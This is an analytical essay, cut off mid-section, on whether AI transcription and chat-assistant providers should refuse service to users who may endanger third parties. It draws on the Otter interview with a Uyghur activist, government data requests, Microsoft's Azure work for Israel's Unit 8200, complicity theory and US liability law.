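# Whether AI transcription and assistant providers should turn away users who may endanger other people

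## How a transcript or a chat can endanger someone else

AI transcription services turn recorded speech into text. Conversational assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions and can summarise or search documents. Both mostly run on the provider's servers, so users hand their material to that company. Much of this material concerns other people. An interview contains the interviewee's voice, and a pasted email thread contains the words of everyone who wrote in it. Those people never opened an account or agreed to any terms.

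The provider is the company that runs the service, the user is the person or organisation that uses it, and a third party is anyone else whose words, voice or details pass through it. Some third parties are sources, who told the user something in confidence. Others are bystanders, who had no say when the user recorded, mentioned or searched for them. For most third parties the worst likely outcome is embarrassment, but an activist in exile or a woman who has moved to get away from a former partner can face much worse.

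People disagree about what a provider owes those whom its users may endanger. Some think it should turn such users away by refusing them an account, or by suspending or closing the one they have. Others think it should serve everyone who obeys the law. Still others would ban particular uses, whoever the user is, or try to make the service itself safer. Which approach makes sense depends a lot on how the harm happens.

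### From the microphone to the server

In the blog post *Is Otter a Secure AI Note Taker?*, Fellow, a rival of the transcription company Otter, describes how an AI notetaker handles data from a video call. The notetaker is a program that joins calls to record, transcribe and summarise them. The user connects it to a calendar, which shows it the user's upcoming calls. It then joins each call automatically and appears as another tile on the screen. It collects the speakers' names, what they say, and when each of them arrives and leaves. It sends this data to a partner AI company, which transcribes the speech and returns the text. The transcript stays in the cloud, where the user can open it at any time. A phone app records without the calendar or the tile, but its recordings usually end up in the cloud too.

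More people could read the conversation as it moves from the user's device to the provider's server and into storage. While the audio is on the device, only the user and anyone who has broken into the device have it. Encryption normally protects it in transit. On the server, though, the software needs the speech unencrypted to transcribe it, so the provider and any partner that does the transcribing can in principle read it too. Once the transcript is stored, so can everyone the user shares it with and anyone who gets the password.

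How the provider uses its copy depends on its own rules. BuildBetter, another competitor, quotes Otter's privacy policy of September 2024, under which Otter trained its models on "de-identified" audio and on transcripts, which "may contain Personal Information". Otter's staff could manually review particular recordings if the user ticked a box to allow it. eWeek's *Otter.ai Accused of Recording Meeting Participants Without Their Knowledge* reports that Otter left it to that user to get permission from the other people in the meeting. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026), explains that many notetakers also create a voiceprint for each speaker, an acoustic profile that can identify a person much as a fingerprint does. Another transcription company, Fireflies, promises in its *Updates to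 Our Privacy Policy, Terms of Service & Data Processing Addendum* to erase data within 30 days after a user deletes the account. This gives the account holder a useful control, but it doesn't help guests at the meeting, who have no account to delete.

A document pasted into a chat assistant takes a shorter path. The browser sends the whole text to the provider's server, and the model generates an answer from it. The provider commonly keeps both the document and the answer in the user's chat history, where the user, anyone with the login and, subject to internal rules, the provider's staff can read them. The people in the document see no tile on a screen and have no way of noticing that someone has pasted it.

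Pasting text into a chat even once can also have legal effects. The same Associated Press story describes a criminal defendant who wrote documents for his lawyers and shared them with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered him to give the documents to prosecutors because he had already disclosed them to an outside company.

### Four routes to exposure

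A third party can come to harm through misuse, through retention, through a government demand or through a leak.

Misuse means that the user uses what the service produces to harm someone, even though the service works as its makers intended. A hundred hours of recorded calls are much easier to search as text than by ear, and an assistant can pick out the one remark that reveals a person's street or employer.

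Retention covers how long the provider keeps recordings, transcripts or chats, and for what purposes. Employees may review them, and engineers may train models on them. ABC News reports that some companies resell data from their notetaking tools.

A government can demand the data from the provider, with or without the user's knowledge. The data can also leak if someone hacks the provider, steals the user's password or opens a link that the user shared too widely. Leaks are a concrete risk for some third parties. In an interview in the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Transnational Repression in the Digital Age* (2025), Zumretay Arkin, vice president of the World Uyghur Congress, describes how China pursues Uyghur activists abroad with spyware, hacking and infiltration of their communities. A state that hacks activists' phones also has reason to try the accounts of people who interview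 them.

Only misuse depends on the user's intent. A well-meaning user can expose a source through retention, a government demand or a leak as easily as a malicious one can. A user who means no harm can also make a leak more likely through carelessness, such as choosing a weak password.

### Phelim Kine and Mustafa Aksu

The best-known example involves a well-meaning user. In November 2021 Politico journalist Phelim Kine interviewed Mustafa Aksu, an outspoken Uyghur activist at the Uyghur Human Rights Project in Washington and a plausible target for Chinese surveillance. They spoke over Signal, which encrypts calls so that even its operator cannot listen in. Kine used Otter to record and transcribe the conversation.

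A day later, he received a message from Otter, which IANS's *Journalists’ favourite transcription app Otter ‘listening’ to recordings* reproduces. Otter greeted him by his first name, gave the recording's title ("Mustafa Aksu") and the time he had created it, to the second, and asked, "what was the purpose of this particular recording". The answer choices were "Personal transcription", "Meeting or group collaboration" and "Other".

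Kine later wrote in Politico that he froze. The message might have been a phishing attempt, or a sign that someone with access to Otter's servers was spying on him. When he asked Otter whether the survey was real, a representative first confirmed that it was, then denied it and told him to delete the survey without answering. Kine described his exchanges with the company, all by email, as sporadic and often contradictory.

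After Politico published Kine's account in February 2022, Otter told The Verge that it would share data only if compelled by a valid US subpoena, and that it had not given any of Kine's data to a foreign government or law enforcement agency. That may well be true, and the survey may have been routine market research. But Kine had no way to check, and Aksu was even worse placed to do so. The security expert Bruce Schneier remarked in a short post, *Possible Government Surveillance of the Otter.ai Transcription App* (2022), that customer service and Chinese surveillance turned out to be hard to tell apart.

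Some of Schneier's readers blamed Kine, and one asked what the point of using Signal was if he then sent the recording to another service. They had a point, since the upload undid the protection Signal had given Aksu. But Kine's reason was ordinary. Typing up interviews is slow, and Otter had made it almost unnecessary. By his own account, even sceptical reporters who worked hard to protect their sources had come to depend on the app. Otter had not made caution easy either. FriendlySolipsist notes in *Otter.ai Transcription Service, Widely Used By Journalists, Has Security Concerns* that the company offered two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, only on its more expensive business accounts.

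This case fits poorly with the view that the problem is dangerous users. A check for such users would have let Kine in, because he was a real journalist with a lawful purpose who wanted to protect Aksu. Turning him away would have kept the interview off Otter's servers, but Otter would have been refusing a reporter because its own security and customer support were not good enough for his source. It seems more reasonable to try improving those first.

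### What governments can demand

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes counts of government requests for user data. "Non-content" requests are for details such as a user's name, email address and payment information. "Content" requests are for what the user typed or uploaded and the model's replies. The latest figures are in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and the older ones are in its half-yearly reports.

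| Requests received | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the non-content requests, 62 of the content requests and one of the emergency requests. The content disclosures covered 84 accounts. These numbers are small for a service of ChatGPT's size, but the total rose from 309 to 794 between the last two periods, though presumably some of that growth reflects growth in use. The table also leaves out US national security requests, which companies may report only in broad bands. OpenAI reported a band of 0–249 for the second half of 2025. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of how many people are affected, since one person's chats may discuss dozens of others.

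OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) requires US authorities to have at least a subpoena for non-content data and a warrant or its equivalent for content, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Foreign authorities must often go through treaties between governments. OpenAI notifies users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional, but the policy includes no promise to notify the people they wrote about. Private litigants can also seek user data, and OpenAI (2026) says it will notify users of those requests where it can.

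Reporters in the United States have some further protection when the Department of Justice wants their records from an outside company. eCFR's *Policy regarding obtaining information*, the current federal rule, dates from May 2025 and generally requires prosecutors to get the Attorney General's approval before they use a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain a reporter's communications records from a company the reporter has a contract with. They also generally need approval to use a subpoena or court order for business records that could reveal sources. An interview transcript on a provider's server would seem to fall into one of these two categories, though the rule does not mention transcription.

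The Attorney General should consider whether the information is essential to the case and whether investigators have made all reasonable attempts to get it elsewhere. Investigators should normally have tried to negotiate with the reporter, and the demand should be narrow. The department should notify the reporter in advance. If the Attorney General finds that notice would seriously threaten the investigation or national security, or put someone in imminent danger, the department can delay notice for up to 90 days after it receives the records. The source has no right to notice. The reporter cannot sue to enforce any of this, because the rule expressly creates no legal rights.

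Under Merrick Garland, Attorney General in the Biden administration, the Department of Justice barred compulsory demands for newsgathering records, with a few exceptions. His successor, Pam Bondi, replaced the ban with a balancing test, according to *Media Organizations Face New Risks from DOJ* (2026), by Bitkower, Cooper and other lawyers at Jenner & Block. The department's *Policy Regarding Obtaining Information* (2025) describes the change as a return to decades of earlier practice. Bitkower and colleagues also cite an inspector general's finding that the department did not consistently follow its own procedures for obtaining such records between 2017 and 2020.

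Two cases from 2026 illustrate how the present rule works. In July, prosecutors sought phone records of several New York Times journalists after the paper reported security concerns about the president's new aircraft. Tucker and Noveck (2026) report in *Officials sought phone records of NYT journalists, relatives* that the subpoenas also covered one reporter's mother and two reporters' spouses, and that two of the subpoenas reached back to 1 January, months before the articles. Prosecutors had also asked a judge to stop the phone companies from telling the journalists, according to NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026). They withdrew the subpoenas on 23 July, when another judge made clear he would otherwise cancel them.

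In the other case, prosecutors wanted 18 months of LinkedIn logs that would show whom certain journalists had messaged, though not what they wrote. A judge forbade LinkedIn to tell the journalists, so they could not object themselves. Yemi recounts in *Reagan judge delivers stinging rebuke over Trump DOJ’s secret records grab* that LinkedIn objected, and that in November a federal appeals court unanimously found the demand too broad and required much tighter limits. LinkedIn protected the journalists' sources by going to court over its users' data, and it did not need to know whether any of those users was dangerous.

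The Department of Justice may soon replace the rule. It sent a replacement to the White House for final review on 1 December 2026, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ may make its media policy even worse*. The text is not public, but the foundation expects the new rule to make it easier to pursue reporters.

### Four cases

The routes combine differently from one user to the next, and four examples cover most of the ground.

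In an anonymized version of Kine's case, a reporter uploads an interview with an exiled activist. The reporter is on the activist's side, but the provider may keep the interview, a government may demand it, or it may leak.

A user can endanger someone else by misusing an assistant. For example, a man might give it calls he secretly recorded and ask where his former partner now lives. If the assistant found her address, strong encryption and prompt deletion would not protect her.

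An intelligence agency transcribes calls it has intercepted. The people on the calls, possibly many thousands, do not know about the interception or the transcription. The law in the agency's own country may permit both. Whether this counts as misuse depends on which agency it is, what it does with the transcripts and who is judging.

A meeting host records guests without asking, probably just to have notes. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that some meeting software does not make it clear that a notetaker is present. Guests may also be unable to spot a separate recording device on somebody's desk. This is surely the most common of the four cases, though the harm is usually smaller than in the others. Michigan Public (2025) carried a report on a federal lawsuit against Otter over recordings of this kind.

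### What a provider can do about a user

A provider that worries about a user has several possible responses. From the mildest to the strongest, they are:

1. Ask what the service is for.
2. Admit the user on conditions. An agency might have to sign a contract that limits whose calls it may transcribe.
3. Refuse one request. The assistant declines to look for the former partner's address, usually because the provider's usage policy forbids it, and the man keeps his account.
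4. Suspend the account while somebody looks into it.
5. Ban the user, by closing the account for good or by refusing to open one.
6. Refer the user to the police. This is the provider's own decision to make a report, as opposed to its answer to a government demand, and it can accompany any of the others.

Turning a user away means suspending or banning them. Milder responses leave the user some access to the service, but even the mildest, a request for information, can frighten someone, as Otter's message to Kine did, whatever the company wanted the answer for. The message would not have helped Aksu either. Kine could truthfully have replied "personal transcription", and Otter would have learned nothing about the risk to the man on the recording. To learn about that risk, someone at Otter would have had to look up the name in the title or listen to the interview.

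## The case for turning dangerous users away

People who want providers to turn dangerous users away usually argue that a provider must stop serving a user if it knows, or would know if it paid reasonable attention, that its service is helping that user harm third parties. In their view, a provider that continues is complicit, meaning that it shares responsibility for the user's wrongdoing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), for example, argues in *Microsoft Took a Step Toward Human Rights Accountability* (2026) that cloud and AI companies have responsibilities once "credible evidence emerges" that their technology may be enabling violations of international law.

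The argument barely applies to a well-meaning user like Kine, but it applies much better to an intelligence agency that transcribes intercepted calls. Supporters of the argument have a well-documented example of this.

### Unit 8200 on Azure

Microsoft rents out storage, computing power and AI tools for tasks such as transcription and translation through its cloud platform, Azure. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, reported for the Associated Press that the Israeli military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate phone calls and audio messages from mass surveillance. An intelligence officer said he could quickly search the text for directions people gave each other, which the military then compared with its own targeting systems to work out locations. Another officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine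 translation from Arabic to Hebrew, although the military says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations.

Microsoft (2025) responded to reports of this kind in May 2025. After interviewing dozens of employees and hiring an outside firm, it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms of service.

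On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation into Unit 8200, the Israeli counterpart of the US National Security Agency. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Yossi Sariel, then the unit's head, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Sariel wanted to keep more recordings than the military's servers could hold. Microsoft engineers then worked on a separate, customised area of Azure in daily contact with the unit.

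Before it used Azure, Unit 8200 could store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it had classed as suspects. It then began to store the calls of millions, and insiders described the goal as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the leaked documents do not show how much of it belonged to the unit.

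Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza, and that the recordings often led to arrests in the West Bank. According to CBS News' *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of some services after review over mass surveillance*, one source told the Guardian that officers planning a strike on somebody in a crowded area would also examine the calls of people nearby. Another said that when the army had no good reason to arrest someone, the recordings were "where they find the excuse". Several sources also said the system had saved Israeli lives by detecting planned attacks. The military told +972 Magazine that it follows international law and acts to counter terrorism.

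How much Microsoft knew is in dispute. The unit told the company that it intended to move up to 70 percent of its data to Azure, including top secret material, and Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. But the summaries of the 2021 meeting do not mention Palestinians. Microsoft says that Nadella attended for only ten minutes, that the work concerned cybersecurity and that it never knew about the surveillance of civilians. An intelligence source doubted that the managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were unaware, saying "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", because they had heard that the unit was out of server space and that the files were audio.

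### What Microsoft ended and what it kept

Nine days after the investigation appeared, Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, based the decision on two principles: Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians, and it respects its customers' privacy. To protect that privacy, the reviewers looked only at Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, and not at the recordings. They found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's reporting. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access without breaking its promise to customers.

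By then the recordings had apparently been moved. The Guardian's follow-up, carried in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, describes a transfer of up to 8,000 terabytes out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first report. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not reply to the newspaper's questions. In December the campaign group Ekō complained to the Irish data protection regulator, citing Microsoft whistleblowers who said the company had rapidly offloaded the data. According to Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025), Microsoft answered that its customers own their data, that this customer had chosen to move it, and that the move had not impeded the investigation.

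Microsoft stopped supplying only some services to the unit, which presumably still has the calls. The ministry above the unit remained a customer, and most of the wider relationship survived. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, lists what the company provides to the ministry: software, professional services, Azure cloud services and Azure AI services, including language translation.

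Human rights groups welcomed the decision and asked for more. In Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), deputy director Deborah Brown called it "an important first step". Human Rights Watch and five other groups asked Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities, suspend any service that contributed to abuses, and end the relationship where it found such a contribution. Agnès Callamard of Amnesty International (2025) also called for an investigation of every contract. EFF urged Google and Amazon to do at least as much as Microsoft had. It also pointed out that the law firm running the new review had carried out the earlier one, which found nothing. EFF asked how Microsoft would compensate the Palestinians affected.

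### Later findings and complaints

Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left in May 2026. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) presents this as an ordinary career move after four successful years. But the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* that investigators from headquarters had come to Israel to examine the sales team that dealt with the ministry. They suspected that local managers had not been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems, and they were examining other units besides 8200. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left.

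The June summary does not mention these departures, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) noted. In the summary, Microsoft promises stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, further checks when circumstances change, and clearer guidance for staff. It has also given employees a way to report misuse anonymously.

The newest complaint concerns another system, an Israeli military app called Al-Munasseq. On 7 December 2026 Ekō and a Dutch organisation, the Rights Forum, asked the Dutch data protection authority to act against Microsoft over the app. Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* reports that Palestinians have to download it to get permission to travel for work, family visits or medical care, and that permit holders must use a selfie and GPS to prove that they have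 returned to the West Bank. Amnesty International examined material from a Microsoft whistleblower and confirmed that important functions of the app run on the company's Dutch cloud. The Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft* reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties had made a similar allegation a year earlier.

On the same day, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning letter. According to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), the groups want the full findings of the review and an end to any product or service "potentially contributing" to Israeli violations of international law. The second demand goes well beyond what most supporters of turning dangerous users away ask for, because almost anything a military buys, even a word processor, could potentially contribute to what it does.

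### When help becomes complicity

A provider can reply that the user committed the wrong and the provider only sold a service. Philosophers who write about complicity have tried to explain why this reply sometimes fails.

Lepora and Goodin (2013) give the most practical account of complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise*. On their account, a helper is complicit if it contributes voluntarily and not by accident, knows about the wrongdoing, and knows that it is contributing, even if it does not want the wrong to happen. They also include culpable ignorance, where the helper did not know about its role but should have.

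How much blame the helper deserves then depends on four factors:

- how bad the main wrong is;
- how responsible the helper is for its own part, which depends on whether it acted voluntarily and what it knew;
- how much it contributed;
- how far it shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

The web page *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out the relationship as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

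A helper with no responsibility, such as a bank teller with a gun to their head, gets no blame, because responsibility multiplies both terms. A helper who does not share the wrongdoer's purpose can still get a lot of blame from the first term. The numbers are imaginary, and nobody could measure shared purpose on a scale. But under the formula, indifference is no defence for a company that knowingly contributes a lot to something terrible.

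The blame is also only *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the helper but can be outweighed by other considerations. Lepora and Goodin had humanitarian workers in mind, among others. An aid organization that feeds a refugee camp may also feed the militia that controls it, and may still be right to stay. A provider could similarly argue that it should, on balance, continue a service that helps an agency commit abuses, because the service also prevents attacks. Establishing that a provider is complicit therefore doesn't settle whether it should turn the user away, but the provider then has to justify continuing.

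In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew made much difference to the result. He thinks each airman was still accountable for the destruction because he intentionally did his part in the joint project that caused it.

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), John Gardner argues that nobody can participate in another person's wrong without contributing causally to it. An accomplice differs from the principal, the person who commits the wrong, because the accomplice contributes through what the principal does. So the user's free choice cannot by itself clear the provider of complicity, since accomplices always contribute through somebody else's choice.

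If a helper joins in eagerly but achieves nothing, Kutz can hold that helper accountable for the wrong, but Gardner cannot. Providers, by contrast, tend to give useful help without caring much what it is for, so Gardner's test is easier to apply to them than Kutz's.

### The agency and the reporter

The four factors give very different results for Unit 8200 and for Kine.

The unit recorded the private calls of a whole population and used them to choose whom to bomb and arrest. Its defenders would say it was protecting Israelis from attack, and a provider with no position of its own might hesitate to judge between them and the unit's critics. Microsoft had already taken a position, since its terms prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Kine did nothing comparably wrong. At worst he was careless with a source's interview, and any serious harm to Aksu would have come from somebody else,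 such as a hostile state.

*Contribution.* Azure let the unit go from storing the calls of tens of thousands of people to storing those of millions. A source familiar with the project said the unit could have bought its own servers for significantly less, so it could perhaps have managed without Microsoft. Still, Microsoft's actual contribution was big. Otter's part in any harm to Aksu could also have been big, because the interview was on its servers. But if the interview leaked through Otter's poor security, Otter would have been at fault for that, not as Kine's accomplice.

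*Knowledge* is the hardest factor to judge for Microsoft before August 2025. It seems harsh to blame a company for not reading files it had promised not to read, but the requests for storage, the engineers' daily contact with the unit and the remarks about audio files were not customer content, and any of them could have prompted someone to ask questions. If Globes is right that local managers withheld information from headquarters, that reflects better on the leadership but worse on the company's controls. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft could much less plausibly claim ignorance, and by late September it had evidence of its own. Otter had no comparable warning about Kine.

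*Shared purpose.* Microsoft seems to have wanted revenue and prestige. In internal documents it called the relationship "an incredibly powerful brand moment" for Azure. Nothing in those documents suggests that its leaders wanted to spy on Palestinians, so nearly all of the blame must come from the first term of the formula. Otter did share Kine's purpose, but there was nothing wrong with turning an interview into text.

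Kutz's account is harder to apply to Microsoft than it first appears. Engineers who built a special system alongside the unit look more like participants than a company that rents disk space to any paying customer does. But if the engineers believed they were working on cybersecurity, they did not mean to take part in surveillance. Gardner's test is easier to apply because the extra storage made a difference to how many people the unit could listen to.

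It seems fairly clear to me that Microsoft had good reason to cut off those services once it had the evidence, and that Otter had no reason to cut off Kine.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

Human rights groups rely more on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights than on philosophy. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in 2011. They are not binding law, but many large companies have adopted them, and Microsoft says its human rights programme aligns with them. The principles set out different duties for three kinds of company involvement in harm.

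| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | A provider's staff publish a confidential interview | Stop, and help to repair the harm |
| It contributes to the harm | A provider gives user data to a government that uses it to prosecute dissidents | Stop contributing, use its influence to reduce any remaining harm, and help to repair it |
| The harm is directly linked to its services through a business relationship | A customer misuses a standard service, with no other help from the provider | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider ending the relationship if that fails |

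The second example comes from the UN human rights office's guide to the Principles (2012). It is relevant to cases like Aksu's because a provider that handed his interview to a government persecuting him could be contributing to that persecution, even if the reporter did nothing wrong.

Even when a company is directly linked to abuse, the Principles say it should first use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the wrongdoer does. If it has too little leverage, it should try to gain more, and if it cannot, it should consider ending the relationship. It should weigh how severe the abuse is, how much its business depends on the relationship, and whether leaving would itself harm people's rights. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company should see a change or leave. A company that stays should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and should accept the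 legal, financial and reputational consequences of staying.

Only companies that cause or contribute to harm have to help repair it, so EFF's question about compensation depends on whether Microsoft contributed to the surveillance or was only linked to it. Microsoft calls its relationship with the ministry "a standard commercial relationship", which suggests it was only linked, but the customised area and the daily work with the unit's engineers suggest it contributed. In its final summary, Microsoft mentions all three kinds of involvement but does not say which applied.

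A company can also move from one category to another. In 2017 the UN human rights office advised that if a bank knows of abuses linked to its lending and keeps failing to take reasonable steps, it may eventually count as contributing to them. The same reasoning would apply to a provider that kept receiving credible warnings about a customer and did nothing.

A provider's leverage also depends on its contract. Globes reports that people in the industry believe Amazon and Google accepted terms with the Israeli government that make it difficult for them to cancel unilaterally. A provider that signs such terms gives up much of its leverage before it learns how the customer will use the service.

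### Drunk drivers, guns and an information broker

American law sometimes makes a business pay for harm a customer does to someone else. Three examples parallel the argument for turning dangerous users away.

Dram shop liability, named after an old word for a bar, is the most familiar example of a business being liable for harm done by a customer. In many states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable to the people he injures on the way home, even though he chose to drink and drive. The rule has limits. New Jersey generally requires that the customer was visibly intoxicated or under age. California protects sellers from nearly all such claims, except those over serving obviously drunk minors. Bars do not have to find out whether a sober customer has a history of drunk driving.

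Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, as described in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who supplies an object to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously can be liable for the resulting physical harm. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother had phoned a Missouri gun shop and begged the staff not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter a gun anyway, and she killed her father with it. The Missouri Supreme Court allowed the mother's negligent entrustment claim to proceed. But the doctrine was developed for physical objects such as cars and guns, and courts have not generally extended it to online services. It also concerns physical injury, and a leaked or misused transcript may ruin someone's life without physically injuring them.

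*Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003) involved conduct much closer to what an AI assistant does. Docusearch sold personal information over the internet. In 1999 a man named Liam Youens paid the company for details about Amy Boyer, including her social security number and the address of her workplace. A subcontractor got the address by phoning Boyer and lying about who was calling. Youens drove to her workplace, shot her dead as she left and then killed himself.

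Boyer's mother sued, and a federal court asked the New Hampshire Supreme Court what duties state law imposed. The state court replied that stalking and identity theft are foreseeable enough that an investigator owes reasonable care to the person whose information it sells, especially when the investigator does not know the client or why the client wants the information. The court answered only questions of law, so it did not decide whether Docusearch had been careless, and the parties later settled. The ruling binds only New Hampshire courts, and it concerned a business that sold information about particular people on request.

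One objection is that these businesses dealt with one identifiable buyer at a time, and often with a danger anyone could see. A bartender can hear a customer slurring his words, but a provider with hundreds of millions of users cannot watch them all in that way, and most of them never speak to its staff.

The objection holds for most users, but less so for large customers. Unit 8200 was one identifiable organisation, and Microsoft's engineers spoke to it every day. A business can also learn of a danger from someone other than the customer. The Missouri gun shop learned of it from a phone call, and Microsoft from a newspaper. Once somebody has given a provider a specific and credible warning about a particular user, having many other users is a poor reason to ignore it.

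The court in *Remsburg* did not require a warning, because it found the danger in the kind of information requested. That reasoning could apply when a man asks an assistant where his former partner now lives, but refusing that one request might satisfy a duty of reasonable care.

The US Supreme Court has been much more reluctant to hold large platforms responsible for their users. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the group by letting it use their services. The court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group's supporters like any other users, and the relatives had not shown that the companies consciously took part in the attack. The decision interpreted an anti-terrorism statute and did not settle what providers owe people morally or under state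 negligence law. It does suggest that providing a customised system to one customer is legally riskier than offering a standard service to everyone.

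## The case for serving every lawful user

When Microsoft cut off some of its services to the Israeli military's Unit 8200, no court had ordered it to, and the military maintained that it was acting lawfully. Some people find Microsoft's decision troubling even if they dislike what the unit did. They think a provider should serve everyone who stays within the law, and that a user who harms somebody chose to do it and should answer for it. In their view, legislators decide which harms to forbid, and a general-purpose tool should stay open to everyone until a court or regulator says otherwise.

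Providers would still comply with warrants and sanctions, and would close an account if a judge ordered it, but they wouldn't add their own rules about who deserves the service. Legislators have to face voters, and judges have to hear both sides and give reasons that a higher court can review. An employee who closes accounts at a transcription company does none of this. A reporter who covers unpopular people also needs to know that her provider won't drop her because somebody there dislikes the people she covers.

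Privacy is another argument for serving every lawful user. To judge its users, a provider has to find out what they are doing, which for a transcription service can mean reading their transcripts, as it might have for Otter in Kine's case. The provider can more easily avoid reading them if it leaves that judgment to the courts.

### The last free choice

The idea that the user is responsible, and the supplier isn't, has a long history in law. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argue that when people trace a harm back to its cause, they normally stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken. The flames are about to die when a second man, acting independently, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say the second man caused the fire, even though he needed the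 first man's flames.

Philosophers use the term "intervening agent" for someone whose choice comes between another person's act and a harm. Michael Zimmerman examines the moral version of the argument in *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985). Roughly, if the intervening agent's choice is free and informed, then he is responsible for the harm, not the other person. For example, a man might search secretly recorded calls for his former partner's address, using the same transcription that the provider gives to thousands of harmless users. He knows what he is doing and nobody is forcing him. If he turns up at her door, the argument goes, he is responsible and the provider is not.

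This argument protects providers less than they might like, because Hart and Honoré require the second act to be informed. An officer who orders a strike because software mistranslated a phone call doesn't know about the error, so his decision doesn't relieve whoever supplied the translation of responsibility.

The argument also fails when someone had a duty to prevent the second act. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, and a thief stole jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the decorator had to pay because he had a duty to lock up against thieves. A provider that promises to keep interviews confidential and then secures them badly is in much the same position.

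### Suppliers who know

The case is harder to make when the supplier knows what the buyer intends. Suppose a shopkeeper sells a knife to a stranger, who uses it to kill his wife. Few people would blame the shopkeeper. But suppose the stranger had explained at the counter what he wanted the knife for. Most people would then blame the shopkeeper a great deal, even though the killer's choice was just as free. So the first shopkeeper must have been excused mainly because he didn't know what the stranger planned.

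A defender of the argument could say that the second shopkeeper is to blame for selling a knife recklessly, and only the husband for the killing. Gardner would disagree, since on his account accomplices always contribute through somebody else's choice. But even if the defender is right, the shopkeeper shouldn't have sold the knife.

American courts have long struggled to decide when a supplier shares responsibility for a customer's crime. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers did not join the distillers' conspiracy merely by knowing what the sugar was for. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a mail-order company that kept sending a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The Court stressed the difference between ordinary goods like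 sugar, which anyone may buy, and dangerous, legally restricted drugs.

*People v. Lauria* (1967), a California case, involved a business closer to an AI service: a telephone answering service whose owner, Lauria, knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. The court threw out the conspiracy charge. Lauria had not billed them at inflated rates, and an answering service has many innocent uses, so his knowledge of a minor crime didn't show that he wanted to promote it. But the court added that an operator who knew customers were using the service to collect ransoms or distribute heroin might be guilty based on that knowledge alone.

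This also seems about right outside criminal law. Most providers know very little about most of their users, and the intervening-agent argument gives them a decent excuse. The excuse weakens as they learn more about a user, and as what they learn gets worse.

### Twitter, Cox and what the Supreme Court left open

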